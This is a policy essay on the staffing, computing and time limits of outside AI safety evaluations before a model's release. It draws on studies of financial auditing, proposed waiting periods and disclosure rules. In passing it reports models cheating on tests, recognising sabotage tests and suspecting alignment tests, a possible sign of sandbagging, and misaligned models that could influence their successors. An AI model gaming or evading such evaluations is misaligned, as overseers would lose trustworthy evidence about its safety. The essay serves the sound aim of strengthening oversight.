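Assessors should compare each update with the last version they fully assessed. Otherwise a developer could make eight updates that each raise the success rate on a hacking test by 3 percentage points, for a total of 24, and none would look large enough to need a full assessment.

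## How many people and how much computing an assessment needs

A four-week window helps little if the evaluators are busy with another model or the developer's servers can't run the tests. Financial auditors face a similar shortage of staff every winter, because most American listed companies end their financial year in December.

### What a crowded season does to audits

López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, compared companies that end their year in December with other companies, and measured how concentrated each auditor's work was in December clients. For example, an audit office that earns $7 million of its $10 million in annual fees from December clients is more stretched in winter than one that earns $4 million of the same total from them.

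López and Peters studied 8,384 company-years from 2006 to 2009. They found that companies with a December year-end had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to meet or beat certain profit targets, both of which can be signs of a weak audit. These companies may differ from others in ways unrelated to their auditors, but such differences would less easily explain why both patterns were stronger where the auditor's work was more concentrated.

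Fees are only a rough measure of work. Heo, Kwon and Tan had better data for *Auditors’ Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*, because Korean law requires audit firms to disclose the hours that staff at each level work and the dates they spend at the client. In 1,016 audits for 2014, companies had to correct errors in 14.8% of busy-season cases and 10.1% of others. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the audits, the odds of an error were about 19% higher in the busy season. The effect disappeared when they excluded corrections of minor errors, perhaps because too few cases remained or because auditors still caught the serious errors.

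Busy-season teams were about as large as other teams but spent 7.1 days at the client instead of 8.3. Heo and colleagues estimate that experienced staff on busy-season teams worked more than 12 hours a day. Audit quality fell less where experienced and junior auditors supplied a larger share of the year-end hours, but a larger share of partners' hours did not have this effect. Quality also fell less where the team had done more of the work before the year ended. Aobdia, Choudhary and Newberger (2024) likewise found in *The Economics of Audit Production* that audits were more effective when teams spent more time on them before the final phase.

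Auditors cite understaffing more often than deadlines as an obstacle to good audits. *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* (Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 776 current and former auditors, most of them from the four biggest firms. Respondents worked an average of 65 hours a week in the busy season and 80 at its peak. More than half thought quality starts to fall beyond 60 hours, while 29% thought hours made no difference. When asked what most impedes a good audit, 58% put understaffing among their top three answers, compared with 47% for deadlines and 42% for fatigue.

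One senior manager in the survey described a worn-out staff member who had left a critical section of an audit basically undone when a hard deadline arrived. The firm issued its report anyway because the team was comfortable that the accounts were right. The manager called this highly atypical and said the same person did excellent work once the workload became manageable.

*How do team workloads and team staffing affect the audit?* (Christensen, Newton and Wilkins, 2021) uses internal records from one of the largest global audit firms rather than auditors' opinions. Errors by junior staff rose sharply once they worked more than 55 hours a week, according to Florida State University's *Managing employee turnover, workload at auditing firms key to maintaining quality* (2021). Audits were better, more efficient and more profitable when more of the team returned from the year before.

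The two thresholds are close, but neither is a proven safe limit. Most firms require at least 55 hours a week in the busiest months, so people who worked well beyond that may have been on audits already in trouble. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviewed this research when it adopted a disclosure rule. Its *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) concludes that several studies link heavy workloads to worse audits, but that no optimal workload has been established. It also cites a study that found no relationship between how busy partners were and the quality of their audits.

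The rule would have made firms publish the average weekly hours of their partners and managers for each quarter. It never took effect, and the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025) recorded its withdrawal less than three months later. The rule left out junior staff, so it would have missed much of the problem. Quarterly averages also hide the longest weeks. For example, someone who works 70 hours a week for six weeks and 45 for the next seven averages under 57.

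### How many assessments run at once

The average number of assessments in progress equals the number that start each week times the number of weeks each one lasts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks. If an outside evaluator had four weeks with each model, it would have an average of about 2.3 assessments (4/7 × 4) running at once for that developer alone.

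A longer window requires more staff only if the evaluator uses it to do more work. Suppose each assessment takes 480 hours. Four assessments in seven weeks take an average of about 274 hours a week, or seven people working 40 hours each, however long the windows are. But if each window lasts one week, the evaluator needs 12 people for that week and may have nothing for them to do the week after. With four-week windows, each assessment needs only three people at a time.

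The number of assessments in progress also varies around its average. If launches came at random, an evaluator that averaged 2.3 would often have three or four at once. The table shows how often it would have more assessments than teams.

| Teams available | Share of time with too few teams |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 3% |

With four teams, the evaluator would still be short-staffed about one day in twelve, even though on average 43% of its staff would be free for other work. Real launches may overlap more often than randomly timed ones if developers hurry to match a rival's release.

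Evaluators would run short of teams less often if they shared staff. Three evaluators with four teams each, serving three developers that release models at this rate, would each have too few teams 8% of the time. If they shared their staff, 11 teams in total would be too few only about 5% of the time. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia because a single organisation may lack some of the expertise an audit needs. Any of these arrangements would require each developer to let more people see its confidential material.

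AI evaluators rarely publish how many people worked on an assessment. The known figures include the six METR staff at Anthropic, the six Apollo staff assigned to OpenAI, and the three METR researchers who reviewed Anthropic's risk report. None of this work was a test of a final checkpoint before release, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many people such a test needs.

Suppose a full assessment needs six people for each of four risks, such as hacking, biological weapons, sabotage and loss of control. One developer releasing four models in seven weeks would then occupy about 55 people. Four such developers would occupy about 220, which could be most of the few hundred people who evaluate the safety of leading models full-time.

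Shorter assessments for minor updates would reduce these numbers. If one of the four models got 20 business days and the others got three each, the developer would need 29 days of assessment in 35 business days, an average of about 0.8 assessments at once instead of 2.3. Deciding which updates are minor therefore affects staffing more than any plausible amount of hiring would.

### Computing and rate limits

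Evaluators usually run an unreleased model on the developer's servers, so the developer's rate limit (the number of tokens they can use per minute) can determine how long the tests take. An evaluator planning 1,000 runs of 5 million tokens each would need 5 billion tokens. Finishing in a day would require about 3.5 million tokens a minute. At a limit of 500,000 a minute, the same runs would take almost seven days, longer than some evaluators have had for the whole assessment.

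Raising the budget to 50 million tokens per run, as AISI did in its hacking tests, would make the job ten times larger. A higher rate limit would solve only part of this problem, because the model's speed also limits how quickly each run can finish. At 1,000 tokens a second, a run of 50 million tokens takes about 14 hours, no matter how many others run in parallel.

An evaluator can do this arithmetic before the window opens and ask for a guaranteed rate. The rate should be high enough to allow for restarted runs and reserved for that evaluator alone. If three organisations share a limit and one starts a large batch on the first morning, the other two may lose a day without knowing why.

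### Which staffing rules have evidence behind them

No known study has tested any staffing rule on AI evaluators. The table separates the rules that have some support in auditing from those that are based mainly on reasoning.

| Rule | Basis | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cap each person's weekly hours across all projects | Auditors' errors and opinions about quality get worse past 55 to 60 hours | Correlations; the right cap for AI evaluators is unknown |
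| Keep the same people from one model to the next | Returning teams did better audits at one large firm | A correlation |
| Keep some staff in reserve | Auditors blame understaffing, and quality fell less in Korea where staff supplied more of the hours | Indirect; the size of the reserve comes from arithmetic |
| Record every hour worked | Auditors admit to hiding hours | The problem is well documented, but the remedy is untested |
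| Set budgets from actual hours | Hidden hours make the next budget too small | Inferred |
| Use a reviewer with a later deadline | Supervisors report false sign-offs less often when budgets are tight | Inferred |
| Guarantee computing in advance | Apollo had fast access to GPT-6 Astra for only two of its three days | Inferred from AI cases |

These rules depend on one another. Suppose a team of four has 300 hours of work to do in the last week before its findings are due. A cap of 55 hours per person allows 220. If the evaluator has no reserve staff, the team has to drop the other 80 hours of work or do it without reporting it. The cap could then produce the same false records as a tight audit budget, while managers believe that nobody is overworked.

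Reserve staff are most useful if they already know the tests. Someone who doesn't know them and joins on the third day of a five-day assessment may take up more of their colleagues' time than they save. Between assessments, reserve staff could write new tests or rerun old ones on public models, which would also keep them in practice.

Staff turnover makes it hard to keep a team together. The University at Buffalo's *When auditors walk, clients pay* describes a study of 20 large American firms which found that constant staffing changes threaten audit quality. It also notes that turnover in the profession can easily exceed 20% a year. At that rate, if people leave independently, a team of five has only about a one-in-three chance of staying intact for a year. Lighter workloads might help, since Florida State University reports that workload is a major reason auditors leave. A study described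 by the American Accounting Association also found better audits at firms whose employees rated their work-life balance highly, but it found no such link between overall job satisfaction and audit quality.

People are more likely to record their hours honestly if nobody is punished for an overrun. An evaluator could treat the extra hours as information about the model, rather than as a failure of discipline, and use them to set the next budget. Suppose its last three assessments took 400, 520 and 700 hours, and the third took longest because the model cheated. A budget equal to the average, 540 hours, would have been too small for the third. The evaluator could allot 540 hours to the next assessment and hold another 160 in reserve for surprises.

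The case for a separate reviewer is unclear. In the Korean audits, review partners supplied a larger share of the hours in the busy season, but this didn't reduce the loss of quality. Those reviewers had the same filing season as everyone else, so the result doesn't show whether a less hurried reviewer would help. Still, it suggests that an evaluator with money for one more person should usually hire someone to run tests and read transcripts, because a reviewer can't easily recover evidence that nobody collected.

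### What AI agents can take over

Brundage and colleagues recommend automating audit procedures wherever possible, partly so that evaluators apply them consistently and can keep monitoring a model as it changes. AI agents can already restart failed runs, compare scores and search transcripts for suspicious behaviour. Giving them these tasks would free people for work that needs more judgement.

Using an AI agent to flag transcripts could greatly reduce the time people spend reading them. At ten minutes each, reading all 6,390 of AISI's transcripts would take 1,065 hours. If an agent flagged 5% of them, people could read those 320 in about 53 hours. They would also need to check what the agent had missed, and reading a random 300 of the unflagged transcripts would take another 50 hours. The total would be about a tenth of the original.

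But if those 300 contained nothing suspicious, the evaluators could conclude only that probably fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts were suspicious, which could still mean the agent had missed about 60. That might be acceptable when looking for a common fault in the test software, but not when looking for sabotage, where a single missed transcript could change the conclusion.

People also have to decide when to trust the agent, and they may decide less well in a hurry. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The workers first answered alone, then saw an AI's verdict and gave a final answer. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews they saw. In one condition, workers earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

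When the AI explained its verdict in words, the time limit made people worse both at accepting correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice. The effect varied with the kind of explanation, and overall the time limit had no clear effect on how often people accepted correct advice. Workers under the time limit averaged 20 seconds, compared with 30 in the other conditions, and rushed more than they had to.

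In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a timer. The experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. They also tended to follow its advice more closely when it matched their earlier mistake, but time pressure seemed to weaken this bias.

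Both experiments used judgements that take far less time than reading a long transcript, so they can't show how much a deadline would affect evaluators. They do suggest a precaution that would take little extra work, in which one person reads a sample of transcripts without seeing the agent's verdicts and a second person compares the two sets of results. Having the same person do both would be weaker, because they might accept the agent's mistakes where they had made the same ones.

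AI agents can also give way to pressure from people. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) tested 12 model settings from four model families, with each agent playing a senior associate at an audit firm. In one case, a company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected about $2 million. After the agent made its own estimate, someone told it the figure was too high or too low, without giving new evidence.

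The agents changed their estimates when the objection came from the partner in charge, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings not when it came from the client's chief financial officer. They were less likely to change their estimates when offered a career benefit, which they identified as a threat to their independence. Some models only made their estimates more cautious, while others changed them in both directions.

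Wang did not test time pressure, and the cases had no correct answer, so the experiment measured how far the agents' judgements shifted, not whether they became less accurate. Still, agents that resist pressure from the client could be swayed by the assessment's own staff. A team leader with a report due that evening might tell an agent that a suspicious transcript is probably harmless, and the agent might agree. The team would then have two judgements that seemed independent but both came from the team leader.

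Wang recommends letting people revise an agent's judgement only when they have new evidence, deciding in advance who may challenge it, and testing how the agent responds to pressure before using it. Evaluators could run that test before they get access to the developer's model, so it need not take time from the assessment window.

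## What should happen when time runs out before release

Even a well-staffed team can reach the launch date with tests unfinished, perhaps because the model cheated or a server failed. The evaluator then has to decide what claims the evidence supports, and the developer has to decide whether to release the model anyway. These decisions are separate because an honest report about unfinished tests doesn't make the model any safer.

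### How auditors report unfinished work

Financial auditors have formal rules for scope limitations, which are stated restrictions on what an assessor could examine that limit the conclusion it may give. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an American standard, auditors can give a clean opinion only if they could carry out every procedure they thought necessary. The standard lists the timing of the work as one cause of a limitation, along with poor records and restrictions the client imposes.

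The auditor's report then depends on how much the missing evidence could matter. Under the equivalent international rule, *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, the auditor considers whether undetected errors could be "material" (large enough to matter to readers) and whether they could also be "pervasive" (not confined to a few items, or affecting a large part of the accounts). If they could be material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of a specific problem. If they could be both, the auditor gives a disclaimer, expressing no opinion and explaining why.

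If an auditor can't count the stock in one warehouse that holds a tenth of a company's assets, a qualified opinion would probably be enough. If the auditor couldn't count any stock at a company that owns little else, they would have to disclaim an opinion. But if the auditor can get the same evidence another way, such as by counting a week later and working backwards through the sales records, there is no limitation to report.

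The rules are stricter when the client causes the problem. Under AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client significantly restricts the work. Under the international standard, the auditor asks management to lift the restriction, then raises it with the board and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If this fails and the possible errors are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where possible and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

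Both standards also control the wording. AS 3105 requires "except for" or a similar phrase in a qualified opinion, and rejects "subject to" as too weak. Auditors must explain the limitation in their own report rather than leave it to the client's notes. Under the international standard, auditors who disclaim an opinion must say that the company engaged them to audit the accounts, not that they audited them. They must also report any other serious problems they know about.

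### What an AI evaluator could say

The developer usually sets the launch date, which restricts the evaluator's work. An evaluator who followed the auditing rules would first ask for more time, then tell the developer's board, and only then qualify or withhold a conclusion.

AS 3105 requires an auditor's exception to describe what might be wrong with the accounts, not just the auditor's difficulty. The same rule would improve many AI reports. "We found no sabotage, except that we had only three days" breaks it, because readers can't tell what more time might have revealed. An assessor could instead write, "We don't know whether the model sabotages tasks that take more than an hour, because we tested none."

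An evaluator could set out the basic facts in a few lines:

- **Window:** working access on 2 March and findings due on 13 March, with two of the ten working days lost to a server fault
- **Effort:** four people and 340 hours, including 20 hours of overtime
- **Planned steps:** 24, of which the team finished 17, replaced 3 and dropped 4
- **Dropped steps:** what kind of flaw each one might have revealed
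- **Deadline:** who set it, and whether the evaluator asked for more time

The overtime belongs in the report because a developer that sees only 320 hours may offer the same window next time.

Existing guidance covers some of this. *Audit Cards* asks evaluators to report the time available. In its playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI asks them to report how many tokens, attempts and hours they allowed the model. ISED Canada asks for uncertainty, limitations and conflicts of interest. Neither OpenAI nor ISED Canada asks how many days or staff hours the evaluators had.

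Like AISI, OpenAI recommends calling a score a lower bound if it is still rising when the evaluators stop. An evaluator who only had time to test a model with a small token budget could honestly report what the model achieved with that budget, but could not claim that the model can do no better.

Evaluators may need to give a different kind of conclusion for each risk. Suppose a team finishes its hacking tests, completes half of its biology tests, and finds that the model recognises nearly all of the sabotage tests as tests. The team could give an ordinary conclusion about hacking, a qualified one about biology, and none about sabotage.

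The international auditing standard is stricter. Auditors who disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. Applying that rule to AI would throw away useful results, since a sound hacking test doesn't depend on the sabotage tests. But a developer could still quote the reassuring line about hacking as though it covered the whole model. Stating in the report's first paragraph which conclusions are missing would make that harder.

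Reports also need to include evidence that weakens a good result, because the result alone can be misleading. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't hiding its abilities. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison runs.

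A disclaimer, in which an evaluator declines to give a conclusion, puts less pressure on an AI developer than on a listed company, which needs an audit opinion. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo, which no rule prohibited. An evaluator that depends on the developer for future access may hesitate to disclaim. No known study has tested whether disclaimers change the minds of people who read AI reports.

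### Matching the claim to the effort

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence an audit can support. The costs are loose estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and anything the company hides |
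| 2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

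Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible.

The levels measure confidence in the conclusion, not the safety of the model. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A developer that advertised a "level 1 audit" would therefore be telling customers how thorough the audit was without revealing what the auditor found.

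A three-day test falls below even level 1. It can still support a narrow claim, for example that the model never leaked a file in 300 runs of ten particular scenarios. But more time alone doesn't raise the level. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is due to last four months, which is long enough for level 2, but that level also requires extensive internal documents and interviews with staff in several departments. A pilot confined to one part of one model's training would not qualify.

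The cost of audits is a reason to reserve longer ones for important changes. A developer that kept releasing four models every seven weeks would release about 30 a year, and auditing all of them at level 1 would cost roughly $9 million to $18 million in total. One level 2 audit of the company and level 1 audits of two major models would cost about $1.6 million to $2.2 million, assuming the level 2 audit cost $1 million.

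### Who controls the published report

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of an assessment secret. A report that explained exactly how to bypass a model's safeguards would help criminals. ISED Canada suggests sharing different amounts of detail with the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. They would also let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

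These reasons rarely apply to the length of the assessment, the hours worked or the number of steps dropped. A contract could let the developer redact dangerous or commercially sensitive details but not these facts. It could also allow the evaluator to say whether a redaction removed evidence for an important conclusion. Readers of METR's study of Anthropic's research, for instance, know that they can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative.

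SecureBio and AISI published their accounts of GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after its release, when many people were already using it. An evaluator could instead publish a one-page statement of its conclusions and unfinished steps on release day, and the details later.

Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw "adverse inferences" if a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite the two auditing standards as precedent. But those standards only require an auditor who lacks evidence to qualify or withhold an opinion, not to conclude that the accounts are wrong. That seems the better default for AI, because a developer might refuse access for fear of leaks or because the right engineer is busy. The evaluator can report what access the developer refused and let readers draw their own conclusions.

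### Whether findings change what developers do

The Belfer Center study, which found few public responses from developers to significant risks, also found little action by governments. It collected 1,120 findings from reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and classed 211 of them as potential safety hazards in identifiable models or developers. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

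Apart from unannounced fixes, the study may also miss problems that evaluators reported privately and the developer fixed before anyone published them.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, done after the study period, shows that an outside finding can change a model before release. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings 18 days before launch, which left OpenAI time to fix the model's weak refusals and have it retested. There seems to be no public case of a developer postponing a release because an outside evaluator needed more time.

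Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She called for measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and mandatory fixes. The Belfer Center reached a similar conclusion after comparing AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have more formal powers. An extra week of testing may achieve little if the developer has no duty to respond to the results.

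### Four ways to handle the release

The developer could release the model on schedule and disclose what the evaluators didn't finish. That is reasonable if the new model differs little from one the evaluators have already examined, or if the missing steps concern a minor risk. It is much less reasonable if they have found a warning sign they haven't explained. Few users read system cards, so a disclosure there would reach few of them, and a developer can't take back model weights that people have downloaded.

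A second option is to release the model to a limited group while testing continues. Fewer people could then misuse it, and the developer can add users as results come in. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months after it began using the model internally in February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

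That post argues against delaying public release unless the developer also slows its internal work. A company that holds back a model but keeps using it to build the next one widens the gap between what its staff can do and what outsiders know. If the model is misaligned, it could influence its successor before being released to the public. The post also suggests that limited release misses most of the benefits of full release, such as showing society what the model can do. It accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term.

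The developer could instead delay release until the evaluators finish. This protects the work best, but someone has to define "finish". If it means reaching a firm conclusion about the model's alignment, the wait might never end, since Apollo wanted experiments for Claude Opus 4.6 that nobody had yet built. A more practical definition would be completing or openly replacing the steps in a plan that both sides agreed on before testing.

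Finally, a rule could require every important model to wait a fixed number of days before release. It would be easy to check, but the days could pass without anyone doing useful tests.

A developer can choose a different option depending on what is unfinished. If the only missing step is a repeat of an automated benchmark, it could release the model and publish the score later. If the biology tests are unfinished, it could keep its strictest biological filters on or limit access. If the model attacked a real system and nobody knows why, the developer should delay the release. Setting these rules before testing starts would stop the developer from adjusting them to suit the launch date.

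### The waiting periods proposed in November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for American legislation, including mandatory testing and a limit on how fast AI can help build better AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a model with significantly greater abilities should not help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and that a government agency should be able to extend the wait.

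Anthropic will try a shorter version voluntarily. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay.

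These waits restrict research inside the company, not public release, so outside evaluators could use the time but aren't guaranteed any before a launch. A 14-day wait includes 10 working days, half of the European minimum, and a 60-day wait includes about 43.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a wait that would cover every internal use except safety testing. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. Any change to the weights would produce a different hash, so the developer couldn't file one version and then use another. The wait would start when the auditor received the hash. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear.

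The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang chose this because a ban on training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Improved training methods would also accumulate during a pause in training and could cause a sudden jump in ability when training resumed.

The rule would apply to a whole family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a waiting period. The developer would be the first to judge whether this had happened, and would face a penalty if it wrongly said that a model wasn't covered.

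Filing a hash doesn't give outside evaluators access. To protect their testing time, the clock would have to start only once the hash is filed and they have working access.

### What current laws and bills require

California's law on leading AI models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a report before releasing a new model. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, the report must cover the developer's tests, its assessment of catastrophic risks and the involvement of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act will require the same from the start of 2027. A developer could comply with these rules while admitting that the outside evaluation was brief.

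Rubio-Licht reported in September 2026 that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI backs, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test models before release. Embedding evaluators would let them start earlier, but wouldn't by itself stop a company from launching before they finish.

The European Commission can already demand access to a model and order a recall. That gives it a remedy if a rushed assessment misses something serious, but a recall comes after people have used the model.

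The American government has also delayed particular models. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes export controls that held up Claude Fable and restrictions on the public release of GPT-5.6. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block releases and internal use, under a defined procedure that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

### Objections to making developers wait

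**Delaying a release helps rivals.** Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A legally required wait would reduce this disadvantage because it would apply to every American developer, but a foreign rival could still catch up.

The delay to research may be smaller than it sounds. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers could keep using an earlier model that is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent, and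 neither estimates how many customers a company would lose. Gould, Bostock and Lifland see the small effect as a weakness because they want to know whether a wait would slow AI enough to make it safe, but it is an advantage for someone who only wants evaluators to finish their tests.

**Safety fixes have to wait too.** Suppose a developer files a checkpoint on day 0 under a 10-day rule, finds a flaw, and files a corrected version on day 7. Read literally, the rule would let staff use the flawed version from day 10 but the corrected one only from day 17. annawang would let the auditor approve a checkpoint early, but only in response to a specific emergency. A broader exception could let a corrected version count the days the original has already waited, provided the evaluators repeat the failed test and a sample of the others. This exception shouldn't cover a version that is also more capable.

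A delay can also leave the public using an older model that is less safe than the new one. Whoever decides whether to wait should therefore compare the new model with what people already use, not with a perfect model.

**A required wait before release could become a new deadline or a formality.** Drug reviewers bunched their approvals before a generous deadline, and AI evaluators might do the same. A developer could also withhold access until day 45 of a 60-day wait, leaving evaluators about 11 working days. Starting the wait only once evaluators have working access would prevent this. Bunching is harder to avoid, but if the wait ended only when the evaluator had filed its list of finished and unfinished steps, the list would at least show whether anyone had used the time.

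Legal liability could give developers another reason to look for problems during the waiting period. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. If waiting 60 days gave a company immunity, it would have less reason to look for problems in that time.

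An evaluator who decides when testing is complete can hold up a product worth billions of dollars without being accountable for the delay, and may be wrong, overcautious or biased. One answer is to let evaluators delay a release but not forbid it. For example, an evaluator could ask once for up to 10 more working days by naming the unfinished steps and explaining why they matter. After that, the developer could release the model with the evaluator's disclaimer attached, unless a regulator intervened.

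Someone also has to check the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, modelled on the board that inspects American audit firms. They also want independent mediators to settle disputes over access quickly. Lifland supports giving the government power to block a model, but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. No procedure will eliminate contested judgements, but a published list of what the evaluators did and didn't test would give both sides something specific to argue about.
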